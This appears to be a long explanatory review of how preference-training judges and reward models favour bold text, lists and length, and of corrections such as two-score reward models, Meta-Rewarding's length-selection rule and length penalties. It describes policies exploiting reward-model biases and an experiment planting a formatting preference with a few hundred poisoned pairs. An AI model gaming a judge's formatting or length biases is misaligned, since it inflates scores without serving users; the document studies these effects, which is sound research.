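| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo, the judge for AlpacaEval 2.0, favoured all six features. Its figure for lists may be slightly too high, because the appendix shows it preferring the list in 44.5% of pairs and rating 53% as ties, which gives 71% when counting ties as half. The reward models' preferences were more mixed. ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of an answer's content separately, was neutral on lists but almost always preferred bold. FsfairX, an ordinary reward model trained on a large mixture of public preference data, also preferred bold but scored answers lower when they contained emojis.

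OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data that other researchers had designed to remove several biases, none of them about formatting. Its preference for bold weakened, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Removing one bias can evidently strengthen another. Similarly, Ferrara and colleagues' strong length penalty pushed a small model towards Markdown.

These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong. A bonus of 0.001 for bold text would be enough to win every pair of answers that differ only in bolding, but it would hardly ever decide between two answers that also differed in content.

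A score of 50% isn't necessarily right either, since bold labels can make a long answer easier to scan. But GPT-4's preference for bold text sometimes outweighed content. In one example, it compared two correct calculations of the length of a building's shadow and preferred the one with more careful notation. When the researchers put the other solution's headings and labels in bold, GPT-4 preferred that one. The researchers chose the example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

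People seem to like formatting too, though less than GPT-4 does. In Chatbot Arena votes, 7.6% of preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of rejected ones. In AlpacaEval's comparisons, which GPT-4 judged, the shares were 42.8% and 16.8%. These answers differ in much more than formatting, and stronger models may use more bold text, so the gaps are weaker evidence of bias than the matched pairs.

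One comparison suggests that the matched pairs can predict the effects of training. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained with SimPO, using ArmoRM as the reward model, wrote bold text in 91% of its AlpacaEval answers, up from 87% for the original model. The share with lists fell from 79% to 76%, and the share with exclamation marks fell from 50% to 31%. ArmoRM strongly preferred bold text, was neutral on lists and tended to score answers lower for exclamation marks.

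### Planting a preference with a few hundred pairs

For the controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback pair in which either answer contained the formatting they were studying, then used the remaining 71,600 pairs to train a reward model built on Llama 3 8B Instruct. On the 200 matched pairs, it preferred bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51% of the time. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so the result for lists is indistinguishable from chance and the one for bold is barely distinguishable. If the small preference for bold is real, it may come from the starting model, which already used bold in more than half of its AlpacaEval answers.

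The researchers then added a small number of pairs made the same way as the test pairs, always marking the formatted version as the winner.

| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Approximate number | Preference for bold after adding bold pairs | Preference for lists after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
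| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | – | 79.5% |

A hundred list pairs among more than 70,000 were enough to move the preference for lists by 20 points. This is probably because the two answers in an ordinary pair differ in many ways, so the reward model spreads the credit for a win across all of them. In a planted pair only the formatting differs, so it gets all the credit. The rest of the dataset contained no formatted answers to counteract this. The test was also well suited to detecting the bias, because the test pairs came from the same procedure as the planted ones.

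The planted bias is weaker than the one ordinary data produced. When the researchers left the formatted answers in UltraFeedback and added no planted examples, the reward model preferred bold 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. The reward model trained with both planted preferences, using 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs, preferred bold 83% of the time and lists 80%.

Preferred answers in UltraFeedback are only slightly more likely than rejected ones to use formatting. In a widely used version of the dataset, bold text appears in 3.2% of preferred answers and 2.6% of rejected ones, and lists appear in 34.5% and 27.9%, respectively. A reward model can turn a slight tendency in its labels into a near-certain preference, as Singhal and colleagues found with length.

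### One pass over the data against three rounds

The policy in the main experiment was a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B from Dong and colleagues. The researchers chose it because it used little formatting; only 0.4% of its answers contained bold text. The judge was the reward model with both planted preferences.

For one-off DPO, the starting model wrote five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, and the answers with the highest and lowest rewards formed a pair. The policy then trained on all the pairs together. For iterative DPO, the researchers split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000 and updated the reference model each round. Because both runs used the same prompts and the same number of scored answers, this is one of the better-controlled comparisons between one round and several.

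The 2025 revision added a run with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that continuously trains the policy on small batches of its own scored responses.

| | Answers with bold | Answers with a list | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| One-off DPO, 60,000 prompts | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
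| Iterative DPO, three rounds of 20,000 | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Dong and colleagues' iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |

After its first round, the iterative policy used about as much formatting as the one-off policy, although it had trained on a third as many pairs. After two more rounds, it used much more than the one-off policy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that past some threshold, more data from the same model adds little bias, whereas training on fresh answers from a changing policy lets that policy keep exploiting the reward model.

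A rough calculation shows why fresh answers matter so much for bold text. The starting model used bold in 0.4% of its answers. If every prompt were equally likely to elicit it, only about 2% of prompts, or about 1,100 out of 60,000, would have a bold answer among their five. The reward model's preference for bold can affect the labels only on those prompts. Once 4.2% of answers contain bold, about 19% of prompts have at least one such answer, or nearly 3,900 in a single round of 20,000. The second round would thus give the reward model more chances to reward bold than the whole one-off run did. Real prompts differ in how much they invite bold, so the true numbers are probably lower, but the second round should still give more chances.

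The starting model already used lists in 27% of its answers, so by the same calculation about 79% of prompts would have had some answers with a list and some without from the beginning. Fresh answers therefore add few new comparisons between answers with and without lists, and the iterative policy's lead was smaller for lists, at 55.6% against 44.8%.

This bears on the AIPO results, where three rounds of 20,000 prompts and one round of 60,000 pairs produced answers of nearly the same length. A judge can act on a preference for long answers from the first round because a policy's answers always vary in length. A trait the policy rarely shows has to become more common first. Repeated rounds may therefore matter most for rare traits, though two experiments with different judges can't establish that.

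The accumulation formula is also simple for a trait that an answer either has or lacks. If bold text earns a fixed bonus $b$ and bold answers are otherwise as good as the rest, each ideal round with a moving reference multiplies the odds of bold by $e^{b/\beta}$. The odds were about 1 to 270 at the start, 1 to 23 after one-off DPO and 1 to 2.7 after three iterative rounds. If the first iterative round ended where one-off DPO did, it multiplied the odds by about 12, and the two later rounds multiplied them by about 2.9 each.

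So the policy's preference for bold grew more slowly in each later round, even though the share of answers with bold rose much faster. Had the factor stayed at 12, bold would have appeared in about 86% of answers after the third round. The formula also suggests that, at the $\beta$ of 0.1 in these runs, a bonus of only about 0.25 is enough to produce a factor of 12. That bonus corresponds to a 56% preference for bold under the Bradley-Terry model.

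Another result in the paper suggests that the planted bonus was modest. The researchers had Llama 3 8B Instruct write 256 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and kept the one that the doubly planted reward model scored highest. This raised the share of answers with bold text only from 38.7% to 49.5%. A reward model whose scores depended mainly on bold would probably have selected a bold answer for nearly every prompt. The 83% preference for bold on matched pairs was therefore consistent, but it was not the main influence on scores. It still helped raise the share of answers with bold in the other policy from almost nothing to over a quarter.

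The iterative run had both fresh answers and a moving reference, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the drift each caused. Dong and colleagues' policy is a partial check because it began from the same model but kept the original reference throughout. It ended with bold in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy trained on planted preferences, even though its reward model learned from ordinary data with nothing planted. A fixed reference evidently doesn't prevent the drift, although the reward model, the prompts and the number of answers per prompt also differed.

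The model trained with PPO used far more bold text than the one trained with one-off DPO, but only slightly more lists. PPO's penalty for diverging from the starting model began at a tenth of the strength used for DPO, so the difference may not come from the algorithm itself.

As formatting increased over the three rounds of iterative DPO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.2% to 20.7%, 28.3% and then 33.1%. Some of the gain may come from GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward bold text, which the length correction doesn't remove. On GSM8K, harder maths problems and a coding test, the iterative policy scored within about a point of the one-off policy. The drift didn't measurably reduce its ability, but its 12-point lead in win rate didn't appear on these tests, which formatting can't influence. As with Yuan and colleagues' policy, it may still have improved in ways the tests don't measure.

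A length penalty doesn't necessarily limit formatting. Storm-7B, which Liu and colleagues trained for three rounds with a length penalty, used bold text in 84% of its AlpacaEval answers, according to *From Lists to Emojis*. The paper doesn't give the share for the starting model, so it is unclear how much of this use of bold developed during the three rounds.

### A reward model with two scores

If a reward model learns to favor bold text, the obvious remedy is to have it learn that preference in a separate output that can be discarded. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu, Soselia and colleagues, 2024) did this for length. Its reward model reads an answer once, but its last layer produces two numbers instead of one, which I will call the quality score, $r_q$, and the trait score, $r_s$. The model is trained toward two goals at once.

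The first is the ordinary Bradley-Terry goal, applied to the sum of the two scores, so that $r_q + r_s$ should be higher for the preferred answer. On its own, this would leave the reward model free to put its liking for length in either score. The second goal sorts them out with a penalty, which training makes as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,\big(\,|\operatorname{corr}(r_q, n)| - \operatorname{corr}(r_s, n)\,\big).$$

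The trait $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer here, and the correlations are computed over a batch of answers. The first term pushes the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero. The second rewards a trait score that follows length closely. A further term keeps the two output layers from relying on the same internal features. After training, the researchers discard $r_s$ and use only $r_q$ to train the policy.

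The method cut the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Length still had some influence. *ODIN* picked the better answer 82.4% of the time when it was the longer one but only 45.4% of the time when it was the shorter one, up from 39.3% for the ordinary reward model.

Some of that gap may reflect real differences in quality that correlate with length. The penalty also never compares the two answers to the same prompt, although that comparison decides the label. It computes one correlation over the preferred answers in a batch and another over the rejected ones, so it only compares answers to different prompts.

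Still, training on the quality score produced better policies. The researchers trained Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with PPO and a simpler reinforcement-learning method. At average lengths of about 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 rated the policies trained on the quality score above those of the same length trained on an ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary runs could also use a length penalty and were tuned more. Eight college students who compared answers of matched length agreed, and the advantage grew with length. These results all came from a single stage of training with one fixed reward model.

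### Applying it to a trait that is mostly absent

Zhang and colleagues used the same design for formatting, with $n$ as the number of bold phrases or list items in an answer. Because only 2 or 3% of the answers in UltraFeedback contain bold text, many batches have none, which leaves the correlation undefined.

When a batch contains only one bold answer, the correlation is zero only if that answer's quality score equals the batch average. The penalty therefore pulls the score towards the average whether the answer is excellent or terrible, so the reward model becomes less sensitive to bold text partly by becoming less sensitive to quality.

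The remedy, called reordering, is to group training pairs that contain the formatting into the same batches and to skip the penalty in batches without it.

| Reward model | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | RewardBench: chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Two scores, bold only, no reordering | 53.5% | – | 81.5% | 60.9% | 70.7% | 77.6% |
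| Two scores, bold only, reordered | 52.5% | – | 97.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% | 87.3% |
| Two scores, bold and lists, reordered | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Ordinary, formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

Without reordering, the two-score model lost its preference for bold but became much less accurate. With reordering, its preferences for bold and lists both fell to about 50%, and its accuracy was either higher than the ordinary model's or within about a point of it. Lists needed reordering less because they are much more common than bold text.

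Deleting every pair that contained formatting removed the bias just as well, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. The researchers attribute the loss to the smaller dataset. They didn't train a model on a random 43% of the pairs, which would have shown whether the formatted pairs were also unusually informative.

The accuracy figures don't show whether a reward model has learned to ignore useful lists. The researchers removed from RewardBench the pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list, so that format bias couldn't affect the result. That also removed the cases where formatting might be part of a good answer, such as when a user asks for a checklist.

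The paper's text gives the trait score as the reward, which conflicts with its equations. By the paper's definitions, training pushes that score to rise with the amount of formatting, so it should have been higher for the formatted copy in nearly every pair. The reported 50.5% and 53% fit the quality score, which is also the one *ODIN* keeps. Naming the trait score is almost certainly a mistake, but anyone reimplementing the method from the text alone would get a judge that rewards bold text.

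### No policy trained on the corrected scores

Zhang and colleagues do not report training a policy on the two-score model. They used it to re-rank eight existing models on AlpacaEval's prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from third place to first, and Llama 3 70B fell from second to fifth. All the models based on Llama fell, but a tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 still ranked above an early GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers suspect that a reward model built on Llama favours answers from other Llama models, a bias the correction doesn't address.

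Another of their experiments suggests that a score near 50% on matched pairs may not stop the drift. The reward model trained without any formatted pairs was close to neutral, at 57.5% for bold and 51% for lists. After one-off DPO with this reward model, Llama 3 8B Instruct still used more bold text and lists than before. Picking the best of 256 answers with the same reward model had a similar but smaller effect, raising bold from 38.7% to 42.3% and lists from 53.3% to 55.5% on UltraFeedback prompts.

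A likely explanation is that the matched pairs differ only in formatting, while a policy's own answers also differ in other ways. Answers with lists probably tend to be longer and cover more points. If the reward model gives higher scores for that extra coverage, lists will spread even if the list itself has no effect on the score, and each new round could make them more common.

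## Meta-Rewarding: choosing the shorter of two near-equal answers

Length can also be controlled by changing which of the policy's answers form a preference pair, with no change to the loss or the reward model. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (July 2024, published at EMNLP 2025) does this by using the shortest answer as the chosen one when several score about the same. Over four rounds in which a Llama 3 model graded its own answers, their average length stayed between 1,943 and 2,064 characters. The rule explains only part of this stability, because the researchers left it off in several rounds.

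### The selection rule

The researchers largely followed Yuan and colleagues. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples, then ran four rounds of DPO on 5,000 prompts each. The policy wrote seven answers to every prompt and graded each one out of 5 eleven times with the same rubric, and the average grade became the answer's score.

Yuan and colleagues paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The new rule adds a parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1, which sets how close two scores must be to count as equal. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, then

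- the chosen answer is the shortest one scoring at least $S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$;
- the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most $S_{\min} + \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$.

With $\rho = 0$ the rule is off and only the scores matter. As an invented example, take five answers and $\rho = 0.25$.

| Answer | Score | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 2,400 |
| B | 4.3 | 1,500 |
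| C | 4.0 | 1,900 |
| D | 3.3 | 2,100 |
| E | 3.0 | 1,200 |

The scores span 1.6 points, so the margin is 0.4. B scores within 0.4 of A, the top answer, and is shorter, so B is chosen. D scores within 0.4 of E, the lowest answer, and is longer, so D is rejected. The chosen answer is therefore 600 characters shorter than the rejected one. Without the rule, A would be paired with E, and the chosen answer would be 1,200 characters longer than the rejected one.

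The drawback is a smaller score difference between the two answers, here 1.0 instead of 1.6. As long as $\rho$ is below 0.5, the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by at least $1 - 2\rho$ of the span, so the rule never reverses the judge's order. At $\rho = 1$, every answer would count as equal and the rule would choose E over A, reversing the judge's ranking.

Because the margin is a fraction of the span, it shrinks when the judge gives the answers similar grades. An average of eleven whole-number grades moves in steps of about 0.09. If the best and worst answers are only two steps apart, a $\rho$ of 0.4 gives a margin of 0.07, and only exact ties count as equal. Yet a preference for length matters most in close calls. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested judges in several languages, found that when judges picked a winner where people saw a tie, they chose the longer answer 68.7% of the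 time. *AudioJudge* (2025) found the same tendency in models that compare spoken answers. A fixed margin, such as 0.2 points, would cover more of these cases.

### Four rounds, with the rule on and off

Meta-Rewarding is named for an extra step in the first two rounds, in which the model also ranked its own judgments and trained on the ranking. For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary self-rewarding, which lacks this step, from the same starting model.

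| | Meta-Rewarding: $\rho$ | Length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Self-Rewarding: $\rho$ | Length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 1,943 | 25.5% | – | 1,943 | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 0 | 1,949 | 27.9% | 0 | 1,983 | 26.9% |
| Round 2 | 0.32 | 2,001 | 32.7% | 0 | 1,940 | 30.4% |
| Round 3 | 0.32 | 2,064 | 35.5% | 0 | 1,967 | 34.9% |
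| Round 4 | 0.4 | 2,003 | 39.4% | 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.5% |

The paper labels the second run as having length control, but its appendix gives a $\rho$ of zero for the first three rounds. The only length restraint it mentions there is a round-one filter that dropped pairs whose chosen answer exceeded 2,500 characters. So a policy that graded its own answers kept them at a steady length for three rounds without the selection rule.

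The rubric may have favoured length very little for this model, whose answers were already nearly as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. That would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that the best length penalty for a judge using nearly the same rubric was zero. Light training may also have limited growth in length. The researchers trained for ten epochs per round but kept an early checkpoint, from the first, second or fifth epoch in the self-rewarding run. If they considered length when choosing checkpoints, that choice also controlled length.

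The different settings also complicate the comparison of win rates. The researchers credit the ranking of judgments for Meta-Rewarding's four-point lead, but that run also used a much larger $\rho$ from the second round on. Raising the other run's $\rho$ to 0.3 in the last round only moved its length-controlled win rate to 35.8%, so a stricter rule in that round doesn't explain the lead. A stricter rule in rounds two and three might have had more effect.

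Meta-Rewarding's Arena-Hard score rose from 24.2 to 29.1, while its answers stayed at about 2,400 characters. Liu and colleagues trained a policy with a length penalty in the loss, and its score on the same benchmark fell over the later rounds.

### One round without length control

The cleanest test of the rule is an ablation in which the researchers repeated the fourth round from the same third-round model, changing only the value of $\rho$. Comparing these runs with Yuan and colleagues' policy, whose answers more than doubled in length, would show much less about the rule, because that policy began as a different model with much shorter answers.

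| Fourth round | Self-Rewarding: length | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Meta-Rewarding: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (after round 3) | 1,967 | 34.9% | 34.6% | 2,064 |
| $\rho = 0$ | 2,063 | 34.7% | 36.1% | 2,212 |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 2,005 | 35.5% | 35.4% | – |
| $\rho = 0.3$ | 1,806 | 35.8% | 32.0% | 2,127 |
| $\rho = 0.35$ | – | – | – | 2,067 |
| $\rho = 0.4$ | – | – | – | 2,003 |
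| Drop pairs with a chosen answer over 2,500 characters | 1,982 | 32.9% | 33.3% | – |

Length falls steadily as $\rho$ rises, so the rule controls length. But without it, answers grew by only 5% in one run and 7% in the other. The paper calls the result "excessively verbose", which seems too strong for a gain of about 100 to 150 characters. Growth of 7% in each of four rounds would have made answers about 2,560 characters long, about a third longer than at the start. The ablation covers only the last round, so it can't show whether growth would have continued at that rate.

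The rule shows little sign of improving quality. The self-rewarding run's length-controlled win rate varied by about one point across the three values of $\rho$, which is within sampling error. Its raw win rate fell as $\rho$ rose, probably because GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, favors longer answers. For Meta-Rewarding, the paper reports win rates only at $\rho = 0.4$, so how much of the 39.4% depended on that setting is unknown.

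The last row comes from the 2024 preprint *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. Dropping long pairs controlled length about as well as the selection rule did, but both win rates fell. This may be because a fixed length cut-off removes the prompts that call for a long answer, while the selection rule keeps every prompt and favors a shorter answer to it.

### Length bias in judging judgments

To train the policy as a judge, the researchers selected one answer per prompt, the one whose eleven grades varied most. The policy then compared its own judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders. The best and worst judgments in these comparisons became a preference pair for DPO.

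In this role, which the paper calls the meta-judge, the policy again preferred length. The winning judgments were longer on average than the losing ones, so training on them could have made the policy's judgments longer each round, just as it can with answers. The researchers therefore discarded pairs whose winning judgment exceeded 1,100 characters in the first round and 1,000 in the second. (The paper doesn't give the unit, but characters are the likely one.)

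These limits are generous, since the rubric asks for a justification of at most 100 words, or about 600 characters. A longer judgment below the cut-off could still win because of its length, so the filter limits the growth without removing the bias. The paper does not show how long the judgments were in each round, so it is unclear how well the filter worked.

The meta-judge also came to prefer higher grades. When two judgments gave different scores, the one with the higher score won 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average grade rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever judgment came first. The last two rounds trained only on pairs of answers.

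### Setting the margin, and what a coarse score can miss

The right value of $\rho$ depends on the judge and changes during training. In the fourth round, Meta-Rewarding's answers stayed the same length at a $\rho$ of about 0.35. For the self-rewarding run, interpolating between the published values gives about 0.14. The two runs shared a starting model, prompts and rubric, so training the policy as a judge may have strengthened its preference for length, though no one measured this directly.

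An error in $\rho$ carries over to the next round, as an error in a length penalty does. At $\rho = 0.3$ the self-rewarding run's answers shrank by 8% in a single round. The researchers could correct for such errors because they trained the policy with several values of $\rho$ in the last round and kept the value they preferred.

A shorter answer can also count as equal even though it leaves something out. Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle with vinegar. One answer ends with advice to boil fresh water and pour it away before making tea, and a shorter one omits this. The judge gives the first answer five 5s and six 4s, for an average of 4.45. The second gets four 5s and seven 4s, for an average of 4.36. If the worst answer to the prompt averages 4.0, these two count as equal at $\rho = 0.4$, and training favours the shorter one, without the advice.

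The rule can favor an answer that lacks a useful sentence as easily as one that lacks padding, unless the judge's score reflects the difference. The researchers acknowledge that their five-point scale often produced ties, and that answers neared the maximum score during training, which made further improvement hard to detect. In Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding runs, the chosen and rejected answers also became more alike each round, which would make them even harder to separate. The paper doesn't test how often the rule drops something useful, which could be measured by having people compare the chosen answers with the longer ones they displaced.

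### Later methods that combine score and length

Three months after the Meta-Rewarding preprint, *Thinking LLMs* (2024), from an overlapping group, replaced the margin with a trade-off between score and length. The policy writes a hidden draft before its answer, and a separate judge scores only the answer. For each prompt, the researchers rescale the scores and the lengths so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then subtract $\rho$ times the rescaled length from the rescaled score. The answers with the highest and lowest results form the pair.

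With the five answers above and $\rho = 0.25$, this method also picks B over D, but only narrowly. If $\rho$ were below about 0.24, it would pick A over E. The two methods treat small gaps in length differently. If B had 2,300 characters instead of 1,500, the margin rule would still choose it over A, which scored higher and is only 100 characters longer, whereas the trade-off would choose A. However, the margin rule limits how much score it gives up for brevity, and the trade-off does not.

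*Thinking LLMs* also gives a way to choose $\rho$ without training several policies, by picking the smallest value at which the chosen answers are, on average, no longer than the rejected ones. In a version that didn't write drafts, answers grew by about 15% in one round without length control, but shrank from 2,878 to 2,787 characters with it. One of the two judges, a 70-billion-parameter language model, needed a larger $\rho$ than the reward model ArmoRM, which again shows that the setting depends on the judge. Like a length penalty in the loss, the procedure holds back useful growth if better answers tend to be longer.

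Choosing among answers with near-equal scores also works for traits other than length. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of margin to make a policy's answers more varied, choosing the most unusual of the high-scoring answers and rejecting the most typical of the low-scoring ones. One of its measures of unusualness was low probability under the policy. Without a correction for length, selecting by that measure would tend to favour long answers, which are usually less probable. A similar margin could be used to favour plainer formatting among answers with similar scores, which would address the drift toward bold text and lists.

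*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) controlled length when comparing answers. Its policy, based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, wrote four answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs. An answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won, but a comparison counted only if the two lengths were within about 20% of each other, and a shorter winner received a slightly higher reward. Summaries stayed near 600 tokens with this restriction but grew past 1,000 within a few training steps without it.

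Under this restriction, an answer much shorter or longer than the other three has no comparisons that count, so it gets the same reward as one that loses every time. The policy therefore would not learn to favor an excellent short answer written alongside three long ones.

Ou and colleagues also reran Meta-Rewarding on Qwen3, without the initial fine-tuning on grading examples. The trained model's summaries were 35% longer than the untrained model's, and its stories 60% longer, while its AlpacaEval answers hardly changed in length. Their own method lengthened summaries by 12% and stories by 21%, and GPT-4o preferred its output in both tasks. They used the settings recommended for each method, which for Meta-Rewarding come from experiments with chat prompts and Llama 3. The longer stories may mean that a $\rho$ tuned for chat doesn't suit other kinds of writing.

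For tasks with checkable answers, correctness can replace the score margin. *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement* (2025) describes earlier methods for reasoning models that favour the shortest correct answer over the other correct ones. These methods can select only from the lengths the policy already produces, so the paper's own method has the policy rewrite its reasoning and favours the rewritten version. One method in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives every correct answer positive weight, with more for shorter ones.

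Favouring short answers can discourage useful work even when, as here, a wrong answer can't be scored as equal to a correct one. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to find inputs that break faulty programs. Its length control subtracts 0.6 from the reward of a long attempt, but only if the attempt earned at least 0.9 and at least a quarter of the attempts at the same problem tied for the top reward. A rare success on a hard problem therefore loses nothing, however long it is. Even a penalised success earns more than a failed attempt, which gets at most 0.2.

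When the researchers kept a length penalty on throughout training, the median attempt shrank from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens. The model also tested the programs less, with a median of 7 interactions instead of 10, and its success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. The researchers therefore alternated phases with and without the penalty so that the model could still learn from longer attempts.

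## Length penalties in the reward, from RLHF Workflow to Nemotron 3 Nano

Meta-Rewarding used length only to choose between answers with nearly equal scores. A length penalty subtracted from the score can affect any comparison, so a long answer can lose to a shorter one that the judge rated clearly lower. In published experiments, such penalties have shortened answers by between almost nothing and about 40%.

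### A charge for every character

Dong and colleagues noticed strong length bias in their early runs of iterative DPO. One reason they ranked answers with a reward model, and not with a judge that compares pairs, was that a single score is easy to adjust. Their penalized reward is

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters and $\lambda = 0.001$. Each extra 1,000 characters therefore costs one point. An answer that much longer than another ranks higher only if the reward model gave it a lead of more than 1, which means a win probability above 73% under the Bradley-Terry model.

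The reward model only slightly favored longer answers. The researchers drew several answers to each of 2,000 prompts from the fine-tuned starting model and correlated reward with length within each prompt. The average correlation was 0.06, compared with 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an existing reward model. They suggest their model was less biased partly because the preferred answers in some of its training datasets were the shorter ones.

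They then ran the three rounds with each reward model, and once more with the penalty. All the policies have 8 billion parameters.

| | Own reward model | Own reward model with penalty | UltraRM-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length on Arena-Hard | 656 | 382 | 745 |
| Length-controlled win rate (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 31.3 | 38.1 | 20.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 29.1 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.7 | 78.8 | 78.9 |
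| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 65.3 | 65.5 | 64.9 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 64.6 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| MBPP (coding) | 60.8 | 62.4 | 60.8 |
| TruthfulQA (resisting common myths) | 62.2 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| ARC (science questions) | 64.3 | 65.1 | 63.6 |

The lengths are probably in tokens, since 656 characters would be only about 110 words, too few for Arena-Hard's demanding prompts. If so, the penalty shortened the average answer from roughly 460 words to 270. The paper doesn't give the starting model's average length, so 382 could be longer or shorter than that.

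The penalty raised the length-controlled win rate by 6.8 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7.0, to about that of the model trained with one-off DPO (22.4). Scores on the tests with fixed answers changed by two points or less, some up and some down.

Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard rewards wordiness and suggest that it needs a length-controlled version. Their evidence is that the policy trained with UltraRM-13B, which wrote the longest answers and had the lowest length-controlled win rate, still beat the concise policy on Arena-Hard. A test by Li and colleagues, in which asking a model for more detail raised its score, supports this suspicion. But the flat length penalty may also have removed content that Arena-Hard's harder prompts needed, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Longer answers don't always score higher on Arena-Hard, since the UltraRM-13B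 policy wrote more than the unpenalized policy and scored lower.

Arena-Hard now has the optional style control, which could be applied to both policies. The control doesn't always change the win rate much. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports 65.0% without it and 64.5% with it for a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning.

The absolute win rates also depend on how GPT-4 Turbo is set up as judge. Under another AlpacaEval configuration, the unpenalized policy's length-controlled win rate was 37.2% instead of 31.3%, a change almost as large as the penalty's effect, so comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons with other papers.

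### The same penalty with almost no effect

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* tried this penalty on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The researchers first trained it with DPO on 10,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, then ran four rounds on 5,000 new prompts each, with PairRM as the judge.

| | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
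|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 901 | 7.58% | 6.34 |
| After DPO on the labelled pairs | 1,409 | 9.93% | 6.34 |
| After four rounds of iterative DPO | 1,709 | 13.13% | 6.53 |
| The same, with the penalty in the reward | 1,689 | 12.19% | 6.60 |
| The same, with a penalty in the loss | 1,613 | 13.07% | 6.80 |
| Preference Feature Preservation (PFP) | 1,187 | 15.24% | 6.88 |

The length penalty removed 20 of the 300 characters that the four rounds added. It couldn't affect the larger increase of 508 characters, which came from the earlier training on UltraFeedback.

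The researchers chose the coefficient by comparing answer lengths after one round. Answers averaged 1,418 characters without a penalty, and 1,414, 1,406 and 1,433 with coefficients of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, so the strongest penalty produced the longest answers. These differences are too small to guide a choice. One round had only about 156 training steps and hardly changed the length even without a penalty, so there was little growth to prevent.

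The number of sampled answers probably matters too. The researchers drew two answers per prompt, so a penalty could only change which of the two won. Dong and colleagues drew 16, so their penalty could result in a short, good answer being chosen as the winner and a long, poor one as the loser. The right penalty size also depends on the scale of the judge's scores. A penalty of one point per 1,000 characters is large if scores usually differ by 0.5 and small if they differ by 5.

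### Keeping the mix of preferred features constant

PFP, the paper's own method, tries to keep the mix of rewarded features at its original proportions and doesn't measure length. It is based on the assumption that drift happens because a judge keeps rewarding whichever feature usually wins.

For each of the 10,000 labelled pairs, GPT-4o infers why the winner won by choosing one of five options in each of five categories: style, tone, harmlessness, the user's background knowledge and informativeness. The style options, for example, are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. A small classifier then learns to predict these features from the prompt alone. For the new prompts in each round, the researchers adjust the classifier's predictions as little as possible until the overall proportions of the features match those in the labelled data.

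This adjustment is largest for depth, the kind of informativeness that matters for length. Depth was preferred in 65% of the labelled pairs, but the classifier predicted it for 82% of prompts. The adjustment lowered that share to 61%.

GPT-4o turns the chosen features into two differently worded system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's question. The policy answers the question once with each prompt. The answer with the higher reward, as implied by the policy's own DPO training, becomes the preferred one, and the policy trains on the pair with a system prompt attached.

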